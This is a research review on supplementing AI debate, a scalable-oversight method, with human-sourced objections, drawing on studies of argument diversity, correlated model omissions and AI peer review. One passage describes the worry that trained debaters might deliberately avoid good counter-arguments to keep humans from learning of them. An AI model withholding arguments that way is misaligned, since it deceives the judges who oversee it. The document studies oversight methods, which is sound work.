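# Human-sourced objections as a supplement to AI-generated debate

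## Why add human objections to a debate between AIs

In AI-generated debate, AI systems called advocates argue opposing sides of a question for a person who judges. Researchers in AI safety proposed the format so that people could supervise systems that know more than they do, but it also suits ordinary readers who are forming an opinion about a vaccine or a planning decision. A human-sourced objection is a counter-argument, missing fact or correction that a person supplies to an argument that AI wrote or runs. Whether such objections are worth adding depends on what the debate already does for the reader and what the advocates are likely to leave out.

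### What debate does for a non-expert

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each agent has a reason to look for errors in the other's case, and the judge only has to recognise those errors once they have been pointed out. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues left to be tested by experiment.

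"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two AIs debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped at Bob's first turn would have chosen Bali without thinking about passports. If the judge had stopped at Alice's reply, they would have ruled Bali out without knowing about the expedited service.

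An AI system is a worse guide when it has no opponent, partly because it can be so persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that, in text conversations about British policy, AI moved people's attitudes 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did, including four world champions. Of the people who initially opposed the stance being argued, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the different groups of human persuaders.

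People seem to judge claims more accurately after hearing two opposed AI advocates than after hearing a single AI advisor. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 before and after an exchange with AI. Two opposed advocates raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single advisor, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, accuracy fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference on little-known science and technology in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Non-experts' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and did not improve with a single advisor. The earlier experiments that Carro and colleagues review had more mixed results. Debate worked best when the advocates could read a text that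 the judge could not see, and when everyone had the same information, it did not reliably beat having the judge answer without a debate.

Nor does an opponent cancel out rhetoric. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, took AI debates about detective stories and rewrote one side's speeches with jargon, fallacies, padding or an early anchoring claim. Judges moved 8.6 points towards the side with the tricks, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. (The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so this is the effect of tricks chosen because they looked likely to work.)

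### The argument that neither side makes

Debate offers much less protection against what the advocates leave out than against errors in what they say. By design, a debate follows one line of argument through an enormous tree of possible ones, instead of listing every argument about Alaska and Bali. The outcome is evidence about the whole tree only because strong opponents chose the line. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where one game between two strong players is evidence about which opening move was best, although it visits almost none of the possible positions.

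*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes debate as a substitute for an impractical process that would generate every argument and counter-argument and show a judge each path through them. This assumes that the debaters can find the good counter-arguments and will use them. Buhl and colleagues worry mostly that the debaters won't use them. During training, a model might avoid certain good counter-arguments to keep humans from learning about them, and according to the paper, nobody yet knows how to rule this out.

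Inability to think of an objection is probably the more common failure. If neither Alice nor Bob had thought of the passport, the traveller would have booked Bali. The transcript would have looked just as complete, because nothing in it would have shown that an argument was missing.

It matters, then, whether two advocates overlook the same things. In their experiments, Rahman and colleagues used GPT-4o for both sides of each debate, and Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 for both. The opposing instructions give the two sides different goals but no new knowledge.

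### The arithmetic of a shared omission

Say that each advocate misses a given consideration with probability *p*, and that the correlation between their misses is *r*. Then

P(both miss) = *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the result for two independent advocates, and the second is the penalty for thinking alike. At *r* = 0 only the first term remains. At *r* = 1 the sum equals *p*, so the second advocate adds nothing.

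Suppose each advocate misses the consideration with probability *p* = 0.3, and the correlation between their misses is *r* = 0.8. Both then miss it with probability 0.09 + 0.168 = 0.258, only slightly below the 0.30 for one advocate alone. When one advocate misses it, the other does too 86% of the time.

If we add a person who is much less thorough than the models and misses the consideration 60% of the time, but independently of them, the chance that the reader never hears of it falls to 0.258 × 0.6 = 0.155. With three such people it is 0.258 × 0.6³ = 0.056. If a dispute depends on ten such considerations, the reader misses on average 2.6 of them with the two advocates alone, 1.5 with one person added and 0.6 with three. On these numbers, adding a mediocre outsider helps the reader more than adding a second copy of a good model.

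All of this assumes that people miss things independently of the models. The last figure also assumes that they miss things independently of each other. Whether these assumptions hold is an empirical question.

### How independent are people from models?

The nearest measurements concern wrong verdicts, which are not the same as omitted arguments, so they can stand in for *r* only loosely. (The arguments themselves do converge: in Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, 65.3% of human writers' main arguments were unique within a debate, against 3.4% of the models'.)

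Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, had a single model play a sceptic, a defender and a domain expert, each checking claims against supplied evidence. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts on 568 questions by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all now old. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of synthetic legal evidence, reports the accuracy of four models and a group of people on the same 999 images. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on nearly 4,000 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe.

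| Work | What the models shared | Correlation between models | Correlation between people and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji | One model, three roles | 0.29–0.98, by dataset and pair of roles | – |
| Spiro | Three companies | 0.74–0.82 | – |
| *Can You Trust What You See?* | Four models | 0.66–0.84 | 0.26–0.34 |
| Shi and colleagues | Two companies | 0.60 | 0.41 |

An *r* of 0.8 for two advocates on one model is therefore plausible, but the value will vary by dataset. Ji's sceptic made different errors from the defender on some datasets and failed on almost exactly the same cases on others. Longer discussion added little information. Second-round arguments mostly stayed close to first-round ones, and agents that share their evidence, as Ji puts it, "cannot add a missing source".

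The easy remedy is to run the second advocate on another company's model. In the formula, lowering *r* from 0.8 to the 0.60 of Shi and colleagues cuts the joint miss from 0.258 to 0.216, a worthwhile reduction, but Spiro's average of 0.77 cuts it only to 0.252, which makes little difference. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect the smaller reduction. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance, and the errors of more accurate models coincided more often.

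People are less correlated with models than models are with each other, but the correlation is well above zero. This damages the arithmetic more than one might expect. If the two advocates jointly miss something with probability *m*, a person misses it with probability *q*, and the correlation between those two events is *s*, then all of them miss it with probability

*mq* + *s* · √(*m*(1 − *m*) · *q*(1 − *q*))

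With *m* = 0.258, *q* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.3, the result is 0.219 instead of 0.155. With *s* = 0.41 it is 0.243, which is so close to *m* that the person has achieved almost nothing. These results are rough, because the measured correlations compare people with one model rather than a pair, but the direction is clear enough. Spiro's forecasting data suggest that the overlap comes partly from models learning from human writing. Before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters' biases across five subject areas already looked much like the models' (a correlation of 0.87, from only five points).

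Shi and colleagues found the same pattern in human raters. Groups of three raters were right on 62.5% of all items, but on only 36.7% of those that the model got wrong. When raters first saw three candidate answers from the model, with reasons, their accuracy on the items it got wrong fell to 20.6%. The researchers did not design the comparison to isolate a cause, but the result fits the worry that people who read the model's reasoning first start to think the same way. Even so, human judgement supplemented a model better than a second model did. Someone who always knew which of two sources to trust would have reached 78–79% accuracy with a person and a model, and 74.9% with two models.

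In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) told models answering forecasting and social-science questions to concentrate on factors that others may have missed. This lowered the correlation between the models' errors and people's, but did not reliably remove it.

In all these tests, people and models answered a set question, mostly from the same material. But the case for human objections is strongest when the person knows something the model could not have known.

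### Three kinds of objection

In a debate about whether a town should close its high street to cars, a resident might supply a missing fact by objecting that the street is the ambulance route to the hospital. A market trader might raise a missing value or interest by objecting that stallholders unload there at dawn and that nobody has counted what the change would cost them. A third person, who has never visited the town, might notice a flaw in the reasoning, which is that both advocates treat the fall in traffic on the high street as a fall in traffic overall, when some of the cars will have moved one street over.

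The differences matter because each kind of objection needs a different check. Someone can look up a fact, such as the ambulance route. No source can confirm or refute an interest, so one can only ask who holds it and how strongly. Any careful reader can test an alleged flaw in the reasoning against the transcript, without outside evidence.

The objections probably also differ in how independent they are of the AIs' mistakes. The resident and the trader draw on their own experience, and a model that never had that information will miss it however many copies argue. In the displaced traffic example, the advocates had all the information they needed and still made a mistake. People reading the same transcript may well make the same mistake, so the discouraging correlations above seem a better guide for that example.

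### What any design has to do

A system that uses human objections has to ask for them, merge duplicates, select some, insert them into the debate and show the result to the reader.

The results of Shi and colleagues suggest asking contributors for facts and interests before they read the advocates' case. Contributors can only identify flaws in its reasoning after reading it, so a thorough design would ask twice. Repeated objections need to be merged, because forty residents may all mention the ambulances and the reader needs to hear it only once. A careless merge could absorb an unusual point into a common one that it only resembles.

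Choosing which human objections to include is harder than it looks, because a simple vote count favours what many people already think, while only one person may have raised the objection that both advocates missed. Shi and colleagues faced a similar problem when they tried to predict, item by item, whether to trust the person or the model. Across 260 configurations, even the best rule for each did on average 0.3 points worse than relying on the better source throughout. Debate is easier in one respect, because readers can be shown an objection without anyone first deciding who is right.

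A human objection can be added by giving it to the AI advocates before they write or by making them answer it in a further turn. The further turn has the advantage of testing the objection, which may be false. The reader then has to see the objection and notice it.

Losses at these stages multiply. If the independent person in the earlier example raises the missing consideration 40% of the time and the selection step discards half of such objections, the consideration gets through only 20% of the time, and the chance of a shared omission rises from 0.155 to 0.206.

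### Three families of design

People have been building systems of this sort for years, mostly for other purposes than debate between AIs.

Crowd-argument systems collect arguments for and against a proposition from many contributors. Some arrange them in a branching tree of claims and replies. Others group arguments with the same meaning and summarize each group in a short sentence called a key point. The strength of these systems is the range of arguments they collect, and most of the work is merging the ones that overlap.

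Deliberation platforms have participants respond to each other or to a shared draft. On Polis, a widely used example, people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. In some newer designs, an AI system drafts a statement for the whole group, and the members criticise it until it improves.

Community Notes is a system on X, since copied by other platforms, in which users write short notes on misleading posts and other users rate them. The public sees a note only if it reaches Helpful status, which requires approval from raters who usually disagree with each other. This selection method is called bridging. Of the three families, these notes most resemble objections to an advocate's claim, because each one responds to a specific post and appears attached to it.

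## What models leave out of public controversies

*Argument Collapse*, by Kim and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence of what people raise and models miss. The researchers gave AI models questions that editors had already put to human writers, then compared the models' arguments with the writers'.

The human essays come from two American publications. In Room for Debate, a New York Times feature that ended in 2018, a handful of invited contributors each answered a question in about 350 words. Kim and colleagues took 1,039 essays from 195 of its debates. They added 448 essays from 61 Boston Review forums, where commissioned writers reply to a lead essay at roughly three times the length of a Room for Debate piece. They left out debates whose answers would change within a year or so, because a model writing later would know different facts from the contributors.

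Five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and MiniMax, then wrote 23,381 essays on the same questions without web access, using three kinds of prompt. The plain prompt contained only the question. The variety prompt contained instructions to write as many essays as there were human contributors, all in one reply, and to vary the positions and reasons as much as possible. The guided prompt contained one contributor's main argument, background and tone, with an instruction to write the essay that this person would write.

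### From essays to unique arguments

Two essays can make the same point in different words. Kim and colleagues therefore had another model reduce each essay to one main argument and its sub-arguments, the reasons and evidence that support it. The same model compared pairs of arguments from the same debate and labelled each pair equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. The first two labels count as a match. On a test set of 100 pairs, two of the researchers each agreed with the model 93% of the time on whether the arguments matched, and with each other 90% of the time.

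An argument is unique if nothing else in its group matches it. Larger groups offer more chances of a match, so the researchers calculate what share would be unique in samples of equal size. For a group *G* of |*G*| arguments, in which argument *i* has *dᵢ* matches, and for samples of *m* arguments, the unique rate is

*U*ₘ(*G*) = (1/|*G*|) · Σᵢ C(|*G*| − 1 − *dᵢ*, *m* − 1) / C(|*G*| − 1, *m* − 1)

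where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The fraction inside the sum is the chance that a sample containing argument *i* contains none of its matches.

If two of five arguments match each other and the sample size is three, the three unmatched arguments score 1 each. Each matching argument scores 0.5, because C(3, 2) = 3 of the C(4, 2) = 6 ways to fill the other two places in the sample exclude its match. The average is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.8. With all five arguments in the sample, it would be 0.6. Without equal sample sizes, a small group would therefore look more original than a large one merely because it has fewer arguments.

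The earlier figures of 65.3% for people and 3.4% for models are unique rates from the New York Times debates, and the model figure is for the plain prompt. In Boston Review, the rates were 78.6% for people and 18.4% for models, and the human rate was higher in 58 of the 61 forums.

The 3.4% figure slightly understates how varied the models' arguments were. Each model wrote several essays per question, but Kim and colleagues compared only one representative argument from each of the five models, which hides any variety between a model's attempts. In the New York Times debates, 77% of the models' arguments matched something a contributor had said, but the models kept choosing the same argument.

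### Are Americans too obsessed with cleanliness?

One New York Times debate asked nine contributors about Americans' hygiene habits. Under the plain prompt, all five models answered that Americans should keep the habits that prevent disease and drop the anxious pursuit of sterility that marketing encourages. Two of the nine contributors had also argued this.

The variety prompt helped. Four of the five models now argued that Americans need to wash their hands more because it saves lives, and four argued that social pressures in the 19th century started the obsession with cleanliness and advertisers have kept it going. One contributor had made each of these arguments. Other contributors' ideas appeared less often. Only one model argued that standards of cleanliness differ between cultures and cause misunderstandings, and only one argued that religious purification is a search for the sacred,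 which psychology alone can't explain. Some models also made arguments that none of the nine people had made, such as that sterile habits keep people apart.

An AI-generated debate on this question should include handwashing. It is less clear what readers would lose if the debate left out another contributor's essay, which argued that trying to control suburban life is futile because grace comes from accepting mess.

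### How far the variety prompt gets

Coverage is the share of one group's distinct arguments that another group also makes. With the variety prompt, individual models covered between 50% (Claude) and 55% (Gemini) of the main arguments humans made in the New York Times debates. The pooled arguments of all five models covered 73.9%, compared with 63.1% for Boston Review.

Pooling the output of five prompts is a serious alternative to collecting objections from people, since a designer can do it in minutes. It also works better on questions that suit two opposed advocates. The pool covered 79.0% of human arguments on New York Times questions with clear yes and no sides, compared with 69.7% on open-ended ones.

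Models with more varied arguments did not cover many more of the human ones. Within its own set of essays, 82% of Gemini's main arguments were unique, well above the human rate, compared with 45% for GPT. But the five models' coverage of human arguments differed by at most five percentage points. Much of the extra variety consisted of arguments that no contributor had made. Depending on the model, only 48–60% of the main arguments matched a human one, and in Boston Review only 27.6% of the pool's main arguments did.

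Some of these additions look valuable. Six people wrote about whether restaurants should keep salt shakers on the table, and none of them argued for removing the shakers to improve public health. That argument appeared in the output of three of the five models. People leave out arguments too, and a debate that relied only on those six contributors would have missed a fairly obvious one.

The pool recovered 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made in the same debate, but only 67.8% of those that one person had made. With the overall recovery rate of 73.9%, these figures imply that about a fifth of the distinct human arguments came from more than one person, and that nearly all the arguments the pool missed came from just one. A designer who turns to people to fill the gap can therefore expect a missing argument to come up once, if at all.

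The models also tend to miss the same arguments. On average, 2.45 of the five models (49%) found each human argument. If they had found arguments independently, the five together would have covered about 97%, but they covered 73.9%. Shared omissions therefore reduce the benefit of combining models, as shared wrong verdicts do.

### When the side is already fixed

Advocates argue an assigned side, so models' tendency to give the same hedged answer when no side is assigned matters less than whether they give the same reasons for a given position.

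Kim and colleagues compared sub-arguments in 16 New York Times debates where at least three contributors and all five models had made the same main argument. Of the human sub-arguments, 41.0% were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models' under the plain prompt and 22.9% under the variety prompt. The guided prompt comes closest to briefing an advocate, because it gives the model the main argument to defend. Even so, each model's guided essays contained only 44–47% of the contributors' reasons for that argument, up from 37–44% with the plain prompt.

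The human reasons were often more concrete. One contributor cited Hurricane Sandy to argue for flood protection. Another, on drug enforcement, noted that over half of federal prisoners were held for drug offences. The models tended to describe general mechanisms and cite unnamed research. For example, where one person recommended complex passwords and regular software updates, the models explained that a company's poor security imposes costs on everyone else. If this pattern holds for AI advocates, they will often leave out specific facts and cases.

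Models on opposing sides also made some of the same points. In 26 debates, Kim and colleagues compared essays by models that strongly supported a proposal with essays by models that strongly opposed it, and found that 12.7% of the sub-arguments appeared on both sides, compared with 6.5% among human opponents. On doping in sport, an essay for legalisation included the complaint that wealthy athletes can afford drugs that escape the tests, and an essay against it included the warning that wealthy athletes would have access to the best drugs. Two advocates may thus devote part of a debate to the same consideration while appearing to disagree about it. The effect is modest, and it almost disappeared when the researchers counted only equivalent sub-arguments (0.7% for models and 0.5% for humans).

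### How much of the gap is real?

The models may have been trained on the older debates, which could explain why their arguments converge. Kim and colleagues therefore checked the six most recent Boston Review forums, published between May 2025 and February 2026. The pattern held. Of the human main arguments, 84.0% were unique, compared with 35.6% of the models', and the variety prompt recovered 53.8% of the human ones. The check is limited because only Google's model had finished training before all six forums appeared. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had each finished before only one of them appeared, and the other two companies do not publish a cutoff date. But a model that retained a debate from training should reproduce the contributors' arguments more easily, so the older debates probably make the models' coverage look better than it is.

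A better objection is that editors chose the contributors, and an editor filling a debate page has every reason to choose people who will say different things. Members of the public each contribute much less. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a small American survey experiment mainly about detecting chatbot-written answers, asked online workers how drone operators should handle their data. The ordinary answers had a median length of 12 words and mentioned one theme. The answers that the researchers suspected of coming from AI mentioned four, although they resembled each other more. A system that relies on the public will therefore need a lot of people.

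Still, models also leave out views that ordinary people hold. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu et al., 2025) surveyed a representative sample of 1,208 Americans on 60 questions and asked how well answers from eight models, now old, represented their views. On average, a single answer represented only 35–41% of the viewpoints people held. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana et al., 2026) found that models cover fewer of a crowd's viewpoints once the user reveals a belief. That is a good reason to withhold the reader's opinion from the advocates until they have written their cases.

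The coverage figures also lack a human baseline, because Kim and colleagues do not report how many of one panel's arguments a second panel of writers would have covered. A second panel may well cover fewer than a model does. Only 38% of the contributors' main arguments had a match among the other four or so people in the same debate, while one model writing as many essays as there were contributors covered 50–55% of the distinct human arguments. The comparison is rough, since the first figure counts every argument and the second counts each distinct argument once, but it suggests that a small group of people would be a poor replacement for the models. People can still supply the arguments that the pool of models lacks.

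The models may leave out less than it appears, because the researchers compared only main arguments. Two of five contributors attributed astrology's appeal to the brain's habit of seeking patterns. None of the five models made this its main argument, but at least one of their essays probably mentioned it in passing, where a reader would still find it.

Finally, an argument may be rare because it is weak. Kim and colleagues measured diversity, and they warn against concluding that more distinctive arguments are better. A debate about hygiene probably loses little by leaving out the essay on grace and mess. But in a debate about overcrowded national parks, one of the four contributors proposed raising entrance fees, which would thin the crowds and pay for overdue repairs. No model made that argument, though it is cheap, practical and relevant to anyone deciding whether to restrict access. The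 researchers did not rate the missed arguments individually, so the study doesn't show how many were as useful as the entrance fee proposal.

### Automatic evaluators prefer common arguments

Kim and colleagues give reasons to be careful about having another model do the rating. They tried six automatic evaluators, some trained to predict which text people would prefer and others instructed to judge text on helpfulness, argument quality or a checklist of criteria. In 102 debates, they compared essays whose main argument somebody else had also made with essays whose main argument was unique. All six evaluators tended to favour the common arguments, which won in 59–75% of debates among human essays, depending on the evaluator, and in 62–72% among the models' essays. Only one of the twelve results could easily be due to chance.

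The evaluators' preference for common arguments may partly reflect good judgement. An argument that several people reach independently may be stronger, and the evaluator that scored argument quality on 15 criteria also favoured common arguments, though less strongly than some of the others. But argument quality is a less convincing explanation for a second result. When a person's essay and a model's essay made equivalent main arguments, five of the six evaluators chose the model's essay in at least 89% of debates. The sixth, trained on preferences in creative writing, favoured neither.

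If a model decided which objections to show, a human-sourced objection would therefore be at a disadvantage both because it is more likely to be unusual and because a person wrote it. Smoother prose may not help much. When the researchers compared only the extracted main arguments and had a model paraphrase the human ones, two of the three evaluators that had favoured the models' versions did so slightly less often, and the third did so more often. Companies also use evaluators of this kind in training, so the same bias may feed back into the models. Kim and colleagues suggest that this pressure towards widely acceptable answers could be one cause of the convergence they found, although they did not test it.

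### Five models in a citizens' assembly

Knowing about a consideration is different from giving it weight. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) examines the weight AI agents give to considerations on 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had discussed. (In a citizens' assembly, members of the public study a policy question together and discuss what to do.) The study ran groups of five agents 1,980 times. In two thirds of the runs, the agents discussed the topic over two rounds. The rest had no discussion and served as a baseline. At the start and end of each run, each agent rated its agreement with a list of considerations, typically 20 to 40, and ranked a few policies, as the human members had done.

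No consideration could go missing here, because every agent received the list. The question was how differently the agents would respond to it. Flechtner measured this by treating each member's answers as a point in space, after putting all the questions on a common scale, and taking the average distance between pairs of members:

*D* = 2 / (*n*(*n* − 1)) · Σ ‖*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*‖, summed over all pairs

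Human groups started at about 18.8 and the AI groups at about 6.5, roughly a third as high. The set-up explains some of this gap. The agents in a group had identical instructions, and the study turned off the randomness that normally makes a model's answers vary, so copies of one model were bound to resemble each other. This problem applies less to groups that mixed models from different companies, but they reached only about 9.5, half the human figure.

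The discussions scored almost as well as a human assembly on an automated measure of features such as justification and respect, averaging 2.94 against 2.98 on a scale from 0 to 4. In the transcripts, however, the agents seldom defended incompatible positions. When they differed, they were usually elaborating separate parts of a shared view. The problem is probably smaller in AI-generated debate, because the advocates are told to disagree, whereas the agents in half of these discussions were told to aim for the common good. But an instruction to disagree determines only which side an advocate takes, and two advocates may still agree about which considerations are too minor to mention.

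Flechtner also asked whether discussion made the members' views hang together better. The Deliberative Reason Index compares, for each pair of members, how similar their views on the considerations are (*ρ*C) with how similar their policy rankings are (*ρ*P):

DRI = 1 − 2 · (average of |*ρ*C − *ρ*P| over all pairs)

If two people's views on the considerations correlate at 0.6 and their policy rankings at 0.2, the index for that pair is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. It would be 1 if the two correlations were equal, even if the pair disagreed about everything. Discussion raised the index by 0.099 in the human assemblies and by about 0.029 in AI groups with detailed instructions. In the AI groups, the index rose most on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and fell on contested questions such as begging policy in Uppsala, Sweden.

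### What persona prompts changed

In a pilot of 60 further discussions on three of the topics, Flechtner tried to give the agents different starting points. For each topic, Flechtner sorted the human members' survey answers into five clusters, had a model describe each cluster as a set of values and opinions, and gave each agent one description. The groups' diversity rose from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human level.

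Discussion still did not improve the index (the change was −0.058, which is within chance). The agents came to agree more about the considerations, by 0.066, but no more about the policies. In the human groups, agreement rose by 0.077 on the considerations and by 0.104 on the policies. Flechtner interprets this as agents adjusting their reasons to fit their policies, while people do the reverse. But the agents may simply have been following instructions, since the descriptions specified which policies the persona would support and the prompt instructed agents to stick to that viewpoint.

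For a debate with a human judge, the first result matters more than the second, because the advocates need to offer different views for the judge to weigh but don't need to agree. The personas succeeded at this. But they were built from real participants' answers, so they are closer to a way of adding human views to the debate than a way of replacing people. They also gave minorities unusual prominence. On one topic, a cluster of one person got one seat, the same as a cluster of 14, which helps explain why the AI groups were more diverse than the assemblies themselves.

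### Cheaper personas, retrieval and training

Personas can be created without survey data. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) compared ways of widening the opinions of seven models on 100 open-ended questions. A one-sentence instruction giving the model an occupation, such as primary school teacher, spread its opinions about 2.5 times as much as the best of four simpler methods. Adding age, race and location did not reliably help, and it narrowed the opinions of some models. Raising the randomness of the output or telling the model to consider diverse perspectives did almost nothing.

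The variety prompt probably worked better for Kim and colleagues than for Yao because they asked for the whole set of essays in one reply, so the model could see what it had already argued and avoid it. Yao added the instruction to separate requests, where the model couldn't see its earlier answers. If this explanation is right, a designer should ask for a list in a single request.

Yao also compared interviewing personas one at a time with putting them in a group discussion. After an adjustment for chance, about half of the opinion clusters from each method were absent from the other, so it is worth running both and merging the results. In the group discussions, telling agents to seek disagreement produced no wider a range of opinions than a neutral instruction did. Yao had no human answers for comparison, however, so some of the extra opinions may be ones that people don't express, as was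 the case for much of the variety in *Argument Collapse*.

*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compares models with people on book reviews. Personas raised GPT-4.1's coverage of readers' viewpoints from 35.9% to 50.4%, though GPT-4.1 is now an old model. A fresh set of human reviews covered 97.6%. The second group of people did far better than any model here, whereas in the New York Times debates it seemed they might do worse. This is probably because the reviews of each book fell into only about five broad viewpoints, which almost any decent sample of readers will include. A group of people can reliably supply the main viewpoints, but is much less reliable at repeating another group's specific arguments.

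Retrieval is another way to add human-sourced objections, since it lets a model search for human-written text and use it in an answer. The models in *Argument Collapse* could not do this, so they may have left out more than an AI advocate with web access would. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, broke 1.7 million answers by 27 models on 155 topics into 70 million claims and estimated how many distinct claims each system effectively made. Answers from most model families had become more diverse over three years, and retrieval increased diversity further. But larger models gave less diverse answers than smaller ones, and every system, with or without retrieval, remained less diverse than the first 40 pages of a Google search.

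Models can also be trained to cover more perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to give several in a single answer and checks them against perspectives people have supplied. Like the survey-based personas, this method requires someone to collect the human views first.

Retrieval has the same dependence to a lesser degree, since it can only find what people have published. People publish a great deal about national controversies, so an advocate with a search tool might well have found the proposal to raise park entrance fees. A dispute about one high street is harder to research this way, because the resident who knows which route the ambulances take may never have had a reason to write it down.

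## Which flaws human and AI critics find in technical work

The resident who knows the ambulance route has information that no model could look up. A critic of a scientific paper has less of an advantage, because a model can also read the paper, its data and the earlier literature. If human critics of papers still raise objections that models miss, the case for human objections doesn't depend on local knowledge alone. Peer review is a good place to check, because a journal or conference asks several experts to write separate criticisms of a paper before deciding whether to publish it.

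*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The human reviews were the journals' own first-round reports, up to three per paper. The AI reviewers ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. They had the pre-review manuscript, its supplementary files and any code, and could search the web except for the publisher's sites. Each could make at most five criticisms.

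Forty-five scientists from matching subfields then spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms. They judged whether each criticism was correct and, if it was, rated its significance on a three-level scale. If it was at least marginally significant, they also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. A "fully positive" criticism was correct, had the highest level of significance and came with enough evidence.

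| Reviewer | Correct | Mean significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human on each paper | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human on each paper | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the top-rated human reviewer, but their correct criticisms mattered more. On the composite score, only GPT-5.2 beat that human by a statistically significant margin.

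However, the composite favors short reviews. The prompt told the models to raise only significant problems, while human reviewers listed 8.8 points on average, including typos, and every typo lowers the percentage. The top-rated humans received 544 fully positive ratings in total, and GPT-5.2 received 259. GPT-5.2 would be a good source for a debate with room for two objections, but someone collecting as many good objections as possible would get about twice as many from the best human. Judgments of significance are also partly subjective, as two scientists rating the same criticism chose the same level only 60% of the time.

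### What three AI reviewers missed

To measure overlap, Kim, Yoon and colleagues counted two criticisms as similar if they concerned the same part of the paper and made the same complaint about it. An objection that a figure lacks error bars and a complaint about its colours would not count as similar, even though both concern the same figure. The team used GPT-5.4 to compare all 65,704 pairs of criticisms, after its labels matched human labels on 92.7% of 164 test pairs.

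One AI reviewer recovered 27.1% of a human reviewer's points, about as many as a second human did (25.8%). The human baseline is low because experts reading the same paper mostly object to different things. *Argument Collapse* has no human baseline of this kind.

Together, the three AI reviewers raised 46.3% of the points that humans made. They did better on the fully positive human points but still missed about four in ten. For 83.0% of all the human points, at least one AI criticised the same part of the paper, though often for a different reason.

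Some of these omissions come from the five-point limit. In a follow-up test on 78 papers, raising the limit to fifteen increased GPT-5.4's recovery of fully positive human points from 26.6% to 42.3%, and its criticisms were no less accurate. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) shows the same effect in reviews without a limit. On papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, a GPT review covered 52% of the concerns that human reviewers had raised, while one human reviewer covered 27% of the concerns raised by the others. But the GPT reviews listed a median of 36 concerns and the human reviews a median of 11, and coverage was about equal after adjusting for length. On *Nature Communications* papers, coverage fell to 33% for GPT and 14% for a human.

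Human and AI critics each miss flaws that the other finds. In the study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 26.0% of the AI criticisms matched no human criticism. The scientists judged 81.8% of these correct and nearly half fully positive.

### Why the overlap figures favour a mixed panel

AI reviewers repeated each other far more than people did. When comparing criticisms of the same paper from different reviewers, 21.0% of pairs were similar if both reviewers were AI, compared with 3.1% if both were human (the study's detailed results give 20.9% and 3.4%). The evidence that AI reviewers overlap more is convincing, but the size of the gap is less so.

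One is a correction for the errors of the AI judge, which found 87.1% of the truly similar pairs in the test set and correctly rejected 96.8% of the others:

true share = (observed share − 0.032) / 0.840

The judge labelled 6.0% of human pairs and 20.7% of AI pairs similar. The correction lowers the human figure to about 3.4% and barely changes the AI figure, so the AI rate is six or seven times the human rate with the correction and about three and a half times without it. The test set contained no human–human pairs, so nobody knows whether the correction is accurate for them.

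The other reason is that AI reviews had about four points each, while human reviews had about nine. Two reviews that make the same four points match on 4 of 16 possible pairs, or 25%, but two that make the same nine points match on only 9 of 81, or 11%. The AI figure would therefore be higher even if both groups agreed equally often.

Looking at whole panels is safer. For 53 papers with three human and three AI reviews, Kim, Yoon and colleagues worked out what feedback each mix of three reviewers would have given the authors. A criticism is unique here if no other panel member made it.

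| Panel | Criticisms per paper | Not fully positive | Unique | Unique and fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 humans | 25.8 | 14.6 | 11.5 | 3.9 |
| 2 humans, 1 AI | 21.4 | 11.5 | 10.9 | 3.9 |
| 1 human, 2 AIs | 17.1 | 8.4 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
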